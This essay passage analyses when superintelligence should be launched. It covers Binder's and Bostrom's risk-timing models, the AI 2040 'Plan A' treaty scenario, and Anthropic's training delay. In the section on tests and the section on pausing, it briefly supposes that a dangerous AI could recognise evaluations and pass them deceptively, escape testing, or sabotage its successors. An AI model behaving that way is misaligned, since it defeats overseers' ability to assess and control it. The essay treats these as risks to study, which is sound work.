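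In this essay, Carlsmith asks what evidence would change the minds of people in each group, and what they would want to do about AI if it did, rather than trying to convert them. Someone who is 95% confident that people will keep control still has a reason to build the brakes if the burden is small enough. A person who is completely certain of this lacks that reason but may still want the brakes for other dangers, such as AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons.

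## How long should deployment be delayed?

Carlsmith thinks the benefits of the first few years of a well-run delay would probably outweigh the downsides. Deciding how many years to wait requires comparing a danger that builds up during the delay with one that safety work can reduce before launch.

Background hazard is the yearly risk of death or catastrophe that people face while they wait for advanced AI, for example from war, pandemics or ordinary disease. Transition risk is the one-off risk of catastrophe from launching the AI. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these state risk and step risk, and traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Background hazard adds up over time. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could. But if a launch carries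 a 20% transition risk, people face that 20% only once, and waiting lowers that risk only if somebody makes the launch safer in the meantime.

### The simplest timing rule

Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes as minimalist, weighs these two risks against each other. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe (*p₀*), and that safety work removes about 10% of the remaining risk each year (*k*). After *t* years, the launch risk is *p₀*e^(−*kt*). If the background hazard is *h* a year, the chance of getting through those *t* years is e^(−*ht*). The chance of surviving both is therefore:

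e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*kt*))

The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would add as much risk as it removes. If the launch risk has fallen to *p*, another year of safety work lowers it by about *kp*. During that year, the background hazard reduces the 1 − *p* chance of a successful launch by a fraction *h*. The two effects are equal when *kp* = *h*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

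In this example, waiting gains nothing if the background hazard is 2.5% a year. Another year would cut the 20% launch risk by a tenth, or 2 percentage points, but the hazard would reduce the 80% chance of a safe launch by 2.5%, which is also 2 points. With a hazard of 1%, the first year's loss is only 0.8 points, so waiting is worthwhile until the launch risk has fallen to about 9%.

| Background hazard per year | Launch risk at the best moment | Wait | Chance of surviving both |
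|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | None | 80% |

The rule assumes that a successful launch ends the background hazard for good. If the hazard would otherwise never fade, the rule also implies that humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the AI is, because something else will destroy humanity if it doesn't. Waiting too long can also lower the chance of survival. With a hazard of 1%, a 30-year wait leaves a 73% chance of surviving both the hazard and the AI, compared with 80% for launching immediately.

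### Whose deaths count?

The assumptions about AI are the same in all three rows of the table, and the waits differ by up to 30 years only because *h* differs. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about *h*.

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would count only the risk of extinction, which might be 0.1% a year. Someone who cares about the people alive today would count their ordinary deaths too, because a fatal heart attack next year would deprive a person of everything a safe superintelligence could offer, just as an AI catastrophe would. A person with 40 years left to live has, very roughly, a 1-in-40 (2.5%) chance of dying each year.

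Bostrom has used both standards. His 2013 rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, implies a low *h*. His 2026 paper takes a "person-affecting" perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so it uses 2.5%.

The dispute matters most when safety work is slow. Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls each year by 1% of its current level. Someone who counts only extinction would wait about 170 years, until the risk was down to 9%, while someone who counts ordinary deaths would launch today, because they would accept any risk below 71%.

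Governments and companies may fall between these two positions. Binder points out that a government could be destroyed in a nuclear war that humanity survives, so its *h* is higher than humanity's. If *h* is 1% for the government, it will launch once the risk falls to 9%, although waiting until it falls to 1% would be best for humanity. A new safety technique could then backfire. If it immediately cut the launch risk from 30% to 8%, the government would launch right away. Without the technique, it would have waited 12 years, and other countries might have used that time to persuade it to wait longer.

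### Forty years or 1,400

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

In his first model, the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. This gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years.

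If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on how much longer superintelligence would let people live. If it only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. The model also includes no outcome worse than death. Commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised the possibility that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 10% chance of a 1,400-year life as bad as the hoped-for one is good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 77%.

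### Waiting for safety work

Bostrom's second model allows any launch date. It resembles Binder's, but it adds up expected years of life, including years lived before the launch. The table shows some of the delays that give the longest life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
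| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Most of the waits are short, either because safety work is so fast that it is soon finished or because it is so slow that people die waiting for little added safety. The waits are longest when safety work moves at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high.

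Even after a long wait, however, the best policy may still be to launch at a substantial risk. When the risk falls by 10% a year, anyone who waits at all should launch once it reaches about 19%, whether it started at 20% or 80%. In a similar example from a commenter who rebuilt the model, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and the best policy is to launch at 32%, for an average of 774 more years of life. A few more decades of work would make the launch nearly safe, but too many people now alive would die by then.

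The 2.5% hazard also makes short delays look more harmful than they are. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the world's population. The model applies the same chance of dying to everyone every year, but most people's deaths are decades away. With *h* at 0.75%, Binder's rule would give a wait of about ten years in the opening example, instead of none. The true wait would be a little shorter, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

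### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then makes the value of a long life more realistic in three steps. He first applies a discount rate, which gives less weight to years further in the future. At 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years today and the 40-year life people already have is worth about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much. In the launch-now-or-never model, this would lower the threshold from 97% to 44%.

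The second step is to suppose that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now. This favours an earlier launch and can reverse the effect of discounting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and life is equally good before and after the launch, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. When life afterwards is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life to start sooner.

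The third step accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics on which twice as much life is worth only about 1.67 times as much. The coin toss is then worth, on average, about 0.84 times as much as the life a person already has, so it is a bad bet.

| Model, with launch risk falling by 10% a year | 20% risk today | 50% risk today |
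|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also with life twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years |
| Also with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The changes partly cancel out, so Bostrom considers the general pattern robust. But with all three included, people who start at a 50% risk and wait 8.4 years still have a 20% chance of killing everyone when they launch.

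### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far, safety work has proceeded at a steady pace. Bostrom thinks the pace will depend on what researchers have to work with, so he divides the future into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. He intentionally doesn't draw a precise line between AGI and superintelligence.

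During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and theories about the real one. From the start of Phase 2, they can run the system itself in a closed environment, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their own work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress, then diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems. In one version, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

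At those rates, the first 1.3 years of the pause remove 48% of the risk. The next five years remove less than a quarter of what remains. The best pauses are therefore short unless the risk is very high:

| Launch risk today | AGI ready now | AGI ready in 5 years | AGI ready in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | None |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
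| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |

Many of the answers are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which Bostrom assumed progress would slow down. If the burst of progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, many of the pauses would probably be longer. The table is good evidence that people should stop waiting when safety work stops producing much benefit, but it can't show when that will be.

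Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI would normally be ready in five years and the launch risk today is 20%. The best plan in the model is to skip those five years, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists. He summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that a ship can cross open water quickly but should slow down as it docks.

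This plan is close to Carlsmith's idea of pausing in the sweet spot. Its rush to AGI brings the launch forward by about four and a half years, but raises the risk at launch from about 9.4% to 10.5%. For people with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying, the earlier launch is worth the added risk. But someone who counts only a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would avoid less than half a percentage point of background risk and take on about one point of transition risk.

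The best pause also depends on the background hazard, meaning the death rate during the pause. AI that is almost general might raise this rate before anyone deploys AGI, by helping people make bioweapons or by provoking a war. If AGI were ready now with a 20% launch risk, doubling the death rate during the pause would shorten the best pause from 1.3 years to about 7 months. A breakthrough against ageing would lengthen it. If the death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old and people discounted the future at only 1.5%, the best pause would be 5 years at a 20% launch risk and 15 years at 50%.

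### Letting tests decide

The decision-maker knows the launch risk in these models, but not in Bostrom's last one, where it could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely at first. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

One pass is therefore weak evidence, but repeated passes provide stronger evidence. Suppose a system is equally likely to have a 5% risk or an 80% risk, an average of 42.5%. A system with the 5% risk passes two tests about 90% of the time, while one with the 80% risk passes both only 4% of the time. After two passes, there is a 96% chance that the system has the 5% risk, and the average risk has fallen to about 8%, before any further safety work.

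With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to the results rather than a fixed date. When AGI is ready immediately and safety work follows the schedule above, the average pause in Bostrom's model is 1.4 years if the system starts with a 1% risk, 4.9 years if it starts at 50%, and 8.9 years if it starts at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another version, where safety work is twice as fast during the five-year stage, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. Tests are an improvement in both versions by the model's standard, because people wait mainly when the results give them a reason to.

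Bostrom assumes that a dangerous system can't recognise his tests, though it could recognise real ones. If the 80% system in the example knew when it was being tested and passed nine times out of ten, two passes would lower the average risk only from 42.5% to about 40%. Developers who didn't realise this and followed the same rule would launch early without good reason. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

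### People who can't wait

The average doesn't show the conflict between people with different life expectancies. Suppose the launch risk is 50% and falls by about 10% a year. Under Binder's rule, someone with 10 years left to live, and so a 10% yearly chance of dying, should want to launch now, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 12.5 years.

People who are ill, poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that if society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many ethical theories do, it should launch sooner than his tables suggest. He rejects the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would favour the young and a longer delay. Old age might no longer bring illness and loneliness, and even now most old people want to live. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would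 give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Not every older person reaches Bostrom's conclusion. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58, calls the position he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Age gives a person a reason to hurry only if the launch is fairly likely to go well, and Haggstrom worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

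### Future generations

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it leaves out future generations. When a patient dies in surgery, other people live on, but a failed AI launch would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone else from being born. One critic compared the paper to advice for someone who is willing to kill others to stay alive.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, and that it is useful to work out separately what each one implies. In 2003, he showed that the impersonal view, which counts future people, can justify even very long delays if they reduce existential risk.

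Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that even people alive today want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and a calculation of life-years leaves this out. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours delay but concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

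A commenter tried to estimate how much that omission matters. In Bostrom's second model, with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait for people who care only about themselves is 8 months, and their life expectancy is 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait 11 years and still expect to live 1,008. The same sacrifice lengthened every wait in Bostrom's table by at least four years. A small sacrifice allows a long delay because the gain from a successful launch is so large. The short delays therefore depend on people being almost entirely selfish, or at least on leaving future generations out of the calculation.

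### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

Bostrom says in a footnote that the launch risk could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. Another commenter took this literally and argued that if a 97% chance of killing everybody is worth taking, then so is killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous.

Bostrom replied that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. The figure is only the risk below which a launch would raise average life expectancy, in a model that ignores inequality and risk aversion. He also suggested that killing randomly selected people might differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected deaths were the same.

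That answers the objection to the 97% threshold. But in some of the later models, which include risk aversion, people still launch at a 20% risk, so a critic could repeat the objection with a fifth of humanity.

### Does time bring safety?

All the timing models assume that launch risk falls over time. The analyst chooses the rate, which nobody has measured. Bostrom presents the models as illustrations of how the factors interact and advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers.

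The assumption matters most for the advice to be "swift to harbor". The contributor to MIRI's *The problem* who denied that there is a safety loop would expect no burst of progress when AGI is ready. If that is right, a developer who hurried through Phase 1 would reach a dangerous system sooner, with no better way to make it safe. Slow progress is a reason to launch anyway in the person-affecting model, because waiting achieves so little, but it is a reason to wait far longer for someone who cares only about avoiding extinction.

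Critics also complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as nearly the only route to a much longer life. He does model a fall in the death rate from other causes, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the discussion, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, and noted that it has been slow so far.

If the model's recommended wait is three years today, it will be two years when people run the model again next year, as long as safety work continues, because the acceptable risk stays the same while the actual risk falls. One commenter had feared that the answer would be three years again, since the average person would still have about 40 years left, and that the model would therefore never lead to a launch. People would keep postponing only if they broke their own rule each time the date arrived, which Bostrom thinks is possible.

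### A pause that goes wrong

In the models, somebody can choose the launch date. Bostrom stresses that nobody has such control, and lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several are strategic objections that Carlsmith also considers, such as an overhang or a backlash. Others are more specific. For example, a moratorium that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, where fewer outsiders can see it, and a temporary ban could become permanent.

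Suppose AGI is ready, the launch risk is 20%, and a pause of 1.3 years would cut it to 10.5%. A person with a 2.5% yearly chance of dying would have an 87% chance of surviving both the pause and the launch, compared with 80% with an immediate launch. But if the chance that the pause would never end were more than about 8%, launching immediately would be better for that person.

Bostrom therefore prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer but is more likely to continue after it is no longer needed, and a worldwide moratorium is even more likely to do so. One critic replied that most of the dangers on the list come from pauses that fail, and that a real pause would end when the world agreed that it was safe to go on, or agreed to take the risk.

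Bostrom concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Kulveit expected people to quote the nautical slogan anyway and forget the qualifications. Even taken at face value, the slogan supports a pause of months or a few years just before deployment, much shorter than the ten-year plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

### Will there be a moment to pause?

Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it widely. The computer scientist Boaz Barak doubts that there will be a clear gap between reaching a capability and deploying it.

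AI companies' practices give some support to that doubt. Halden could use its new model internally from the day training finished, then offer it to a few customers, then to everyone, and connect it to more tools along the way. No single step would clearly be the launch. The model would also keep changing, so the version researchers studied in the first month might not be the one on sale in the sixth. A company can create a gap on purpose, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but in Bostrom's example the fastest stage of the burst of safety progress alone takes 3.6 months.

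Bostrom accepts that the launch may be a gradual process rather than a single event, and thinks the same considerations would still apply. That seems right for the basic trade-off, since a company can ask at each step whether another month of safety work would remove more risk than the delay would add. The advice about when to pause is less robust, because it depends on being able to study the finished system before it can do much harm. If a model can escape from a test or sabotage its successors, some of the transition risk occurs during the pause.

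## What would a planned delay look like?

Bostrom's models give a waiting time, but a government that wanted to wait would also have to decide who stops, at what level of capability, and how to check that its rivals have stopped too. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and four others, works through these decisions year by year. It calls its proposal Plan A. In its scenario, governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

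Plan A is a recommendation that its writers don't expect governments to follow, but they intend the later events in the story as predictions of what would happen if governments did. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to Plan A, explains the story's assumptions in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it normally would, including working against the US when it has a reason to.

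### From 2029 to 2040

In the story, a series of alarming new models in the late 2020s convinces the US government that it can't control AI while racing China. It proposes joint rules, and China accepts in 2029. The writers find this plausible because China shares many of the same fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

In the race between countries A and B, each side's best choice depended on whether it expected the other to hold back. Plan A is meant to work even if both sides expect cheating. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They then trace existing chips through customer records and searches for large data centres. The writers estimate this would locate 98.5% of the existing chips. Finally, the governments move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor how the other's chips are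 used. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

The timetable in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* shows how the path moves along the capability scale:

| Years | Capability ceiling | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | No new models | The US and China make their deal, and people keep using existing models |
| 2030–2035 | Rises to the level of top human experts | Most countries join a consortium, and AI takes over most work |
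| 2035–2039 | Stays at that level | Researchers and AI systems work on alignment |
| From 2040 | Rises to superintelligence | AI receives authority over critical systems |

Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate and at the same time. OpenAI's proposed limits would also move as safeguards improve. Existing companies still train and sell the models, but all AI research is public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

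The long pause comes at "top-expert-dominating AI", as Kokotajlo calls it in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. Lifland describes this as AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Alexander's reasons for stopping there are that today's alignment methods might still mostly work on such systems and that, if those methods failed, people could contain the systems in secure, monitored data centres. The plan is therefore a version of Carlsmith's pause in the sweet spot that adds dates and a treaty.

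In the scenario, the pause doesn't stop economic growth. By 2035, AI does about 85% of the work and the economy doubles every year. The US government pays each citizen a dividend, which rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend can rise this much only because it is tied to the supply of computing power, which grows rapidly in the scenario.

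Growth this fast creates a new race between countries. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of US to Chinese output would grow about ninefold in ten years ((2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9). The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them can inspect.

In the story, governments give the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned. Elected leaders and party chiefs still make policy, but an AI could refuse a launch order from someone attempting a coup. This handover comes before superintelligence because a method that reliably aligns expert-level AI may not work on something far more capable. The AIs begin improving themselves soon afterwards, but Alexander says the timing is only for the sake of the narrative. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure,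 he would give them until then.

### Why not go slower?

The writers also set a limit on how slowly AI development should go, mainly because treaties lapse. The START agreements on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, which then expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted about two years. If an AI deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. A government that used those fifty years badly would probably return to racing.

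Hidden chips also limit a planned delay. The writers assume that each side cheats as much as it can, so a secret project might have the 1.5% of chips that inspectors can't find. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage.

That estimate is much longer than Carlsmith's figures might suggest. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a project with 1.5% of the chips could match in about four years what the full stock of chips could do at the start. The longer estimate could still be right, because a project with few chips can run few experiments, and matching an old model is easier than getting ahead of the rest of the world. But Plan A's open research would also help the cheats.

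Dangerous training also gets easier for people who have never hidden a chip. Ten years contains 15 of those eight-month halvings, so a training run that needs 100,000 chips at the start would need about three by the end. If the halvings came every two years, it would still need about 3,000. Inspectors might find 3,000 chips, but they have no hope of finding three. Alexander thinks governments could slow this trend with little sacrifice, but that stopping it might require authoritarian measures or slower economic growth. The ten-year schedule therefore works only if the trend slows a great deal.

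Alexander adds a reason to limit the delay that isn't in the main text of Plan A: a safe AI might reduce the background risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers. He worries far less about these dangers than about AI over the next five years, but expects the balance to shift as alignment work reduces the risk from AI. He thinks the right delay is decades at most. Plan A's dates are provisional, and its writers would recommend a slower or faster path if their calculations changed.

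### Plans B, C, D and S

AI Futures Project contrasts Plan A with four alternatives, which represent the main ways the US could respond, or fail to respond, to superintelligence. Plan S is a halt, in which an international agreement would prevent superintelligence until people knew how to build it safely, however long that took. Plan B is Lifland's fallback if China refuses any deal. The US would develop AI no faster than it had to and would also try to slow China down.

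Ryan Greenblatt, another of the six writers, had labeled plans A to D in a 2025 essay, from most to least political will. Plan C relied on a leading company to use its head start to work on safety. Plan D relied on a small group of worried employees at a company that was mostly unwilling to do so.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that there is a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something similar. Even under Plan A, he put the chance of catastrophe at roughly 15%.

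A plan that will probably never happen can still be worth promoting. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% without Plan A and 15% with it. If campaigners raised the chance of Plan A from 10% to 20%, the overall risk would fall from 46.5% to 43%. But there would still be an 80% chance that Plan A doesn't happen, so it would make sense to work on Plan B too.

Plan A is hard to compare with its rivals because it is more detailed. Larsen (2026), the scenario's lead author, notes in *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, that nobody has publicly worked through any other proposal as a story in comparable depth. A vague plan can look better than a detailed one because its problems are still hidden. Larsen wants people to write competing scenarios, and says that much about Plan A's feasibility still needs research.

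### Would governments do it?

Many critics doubt the politics more than the engineering. One reader objected in a comment on the launch post for AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that the story requires American leaders to adopt the AI safety community's worldview by 2028. They would have to believe that there is a race to superintelligence and that AI policy is therefore inseparable from China policy. The reader argued that most politicians see the two as unrelated. Semafor's *View* columnist thought the plan read "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed.

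Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group aimed for careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more savvy people would turn the plan into something compelling. That explains the tone but doesn't make a deal more likely. A better reply to doubts about a deal is that he already accounts for the politics in his own odds. Someone who thinks Plan A is improbable agrees with him, and the remaining dispute is whether it would be good.

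The group has also become more flexible about the order of events. In the scenario, the international deal comes before serious domestic regulation. *How to pace the US frontier*, a later AI Futures Project post, suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good in practice.

A US delay would reduce the country's lead over China less than many people fear if the analysis in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is right. Chinese AI is about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow the Americans closely, for example by training on the outputs of American models. If US companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would reduce the US lead, though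 probably not eliminate it. The US could therefore begin alone, but its lead is too small for a ten-year delay.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than political will. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Kokotajlo wrote in November that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. That is two years before the deal in his scenario. If engineers started on the monitoring technology now and needed the full two years, they would finish in late 2028. This is a strong argument for Lifland's preferred order, in which the US pauses AI research before it negotiates.

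### Who would own the AI?

The reader who questioned the politics also thought the US government might take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the scenario. The Defense Production Act already gives the government wide powers over industry, and many voters dislike the companies. In an election about AI, a candidate could gain an advantage over rivals by promising a takeover. The reader doubted that any government frightened enough to make a deal with China would leave superintelligence in private hands.

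A takeover wouldn't necessarily break the deal, because inspectors can check a data centre whoever owns it. But it would undermine one of Plan A's main purposes, which is for many companies in many countries to have advanced AI so that no small group can use it to seize power. A president who controlled every American AI company would lead such a group. Plan A therefore needs rules about ownership as well as chips, particularly if the public grows angrier with the companies.

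### A cheaper method, or a longer halt

Plan A's inspectors count chips, so a new training method that needed very few could suddenly make inspections ineffective. Plan A allows for a gradual fall in the number of chips needed for training but can't rule out a sudden drop. The risk may grow during the pause, when vast numbers of expert-level AIs are doing research. Public research would add to the risk if one of these AIs published such a method, although publication would also warn every government at once. Alexander accepts that inspections can't support a deal once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. He proposes finishing the alignment work before then, but that wouldn't help if the discovery came in 2032.

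Supporters of a longer halt can use the same problem to argue for Plan S. If nobody trains expert-level AI, no such AI can discover the method. Governments could go further and dismantle the industry that makes the chips. But a halt gives anyone who cheats successfully a bigger advantage. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little, because everyone else would have far more computing power and advanced AI of their own. If everyone else had given up both, the same project might overtake them.

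The 15% risk that remains under Plan A is another argument for waiting. Suppose all of it came from the final step in 2040, and each further year of alignment work would remove a tenth of what was left. By Binder's rule, people should take that step only if waiting carried a hazard of at least 1.8% a year, so they should wait if the deal was stable and the other dangers were small. But some of the 15% presumably comes from the years before 2040, when the deal could collapse or an AI could escape, and waiting longer would increase that part of the risk.

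The Plan A and Plan S camps are closer than they appear. Lifland names both plans as examples of the deal he wants the US to negotiate. Both begin with a halt to new models, so governments could sign the first stage without agreeing on how long the halt should last.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's November 2026 delay is more like a small piece of Greenblatt's Plan C. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial", given how short the companies' leads are. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January.

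Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model for capability research, but alignment and security work is exempt. The company decides which research is which, and the distinction can be difficult because a better way to find errors in a model's reasoning might make the model both safer and more capable.

Plan A gives a rival's inspectors access to the data centres, whereas outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for most of what it says about its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Its writer still believes that something was delayed. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to improve protection against theft of the model, in a filing to investors on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the filing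 is good evidence that the delay is real, but it also shows that Amodei's announcement wasn't entirely new.

Other companies have paused under similar pressure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but the company released it anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With a rule like this, the least careful company can lower the standard for the others.

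### How six weeks becomes three days

Lifland and his colleagues used a computer model of AI takeoff to reach their median estimate that Anthropic's training delay gains two or three days. They assumed that pretraining started six weeks late while the company's other research continued.

The effect is small because the company loses only the extra help that the new model would have given. Suppose, using made-up speeds, that Anthropic's researchers work 1.9 times as fast with their current AI as they would with none, and that the next model would raise this to 2. During a 42-day delay, they would work at 95% of the speed they could have reached, losing about two days of progress.

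A 14-day wait slows research more if a company applies it to every new model, because its researchers are then always using slightly old AI. The gap between old and new also widens as progress accelerates. If the pace of research doubled every 100 days, a two-week lag would slow research by about 9%, which adds up to two weeks lost over the next five months.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence. The first two columns of results are Lifland's medians, and the last is theirs:

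| Wait before using each new model for capabilities research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays grow from left to right because the lag has longer to accumulate. The two sets of estimates are consistent with each other, but any mistake in the model would affect both. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time.

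The second row matters because Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock point out that his proposal wouldn't gain the extra year or two he wants. They estimate that a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Lifland would make the wait longer, and sees more promise than Amodei does in capping the computing power companies can use for AI research.

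These estimates leave out what Anthropic does with the time. If it uses the six weeks to make the next model much harder to steal, that model will be safer from its first day, even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. In Carlsmith's terms, the forecasters estimated how far the delay holds back the frontier, while Amodei argues for the delay mostly as a way to extend the safety range.

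## Do such maps improve decisions?

Two directors might vote differently on the same facts if one saw Anthropic's six-week delay on a chart of arrival dates and the other saw it on a diagram with a safety range. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how tree diagrams and stories affect judgement. Their experiments dealt with cars, diplomacy and freight, but readers of AI maps have to make the same kinds of judgement.

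### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They asked each person to imagine 100 trips delayed by such a failure and divide them among the branches. The full tree had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a tree with only three of the named branches, so they should have counted the trips that belonged to the missing branches under "all other problems".

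It grew far too little. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the average share of failures that people put under "all other problems":

| Who saw the tree | Missing branches | Share with the full tree | Correct share with branches missing | Actual share with branches missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
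| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

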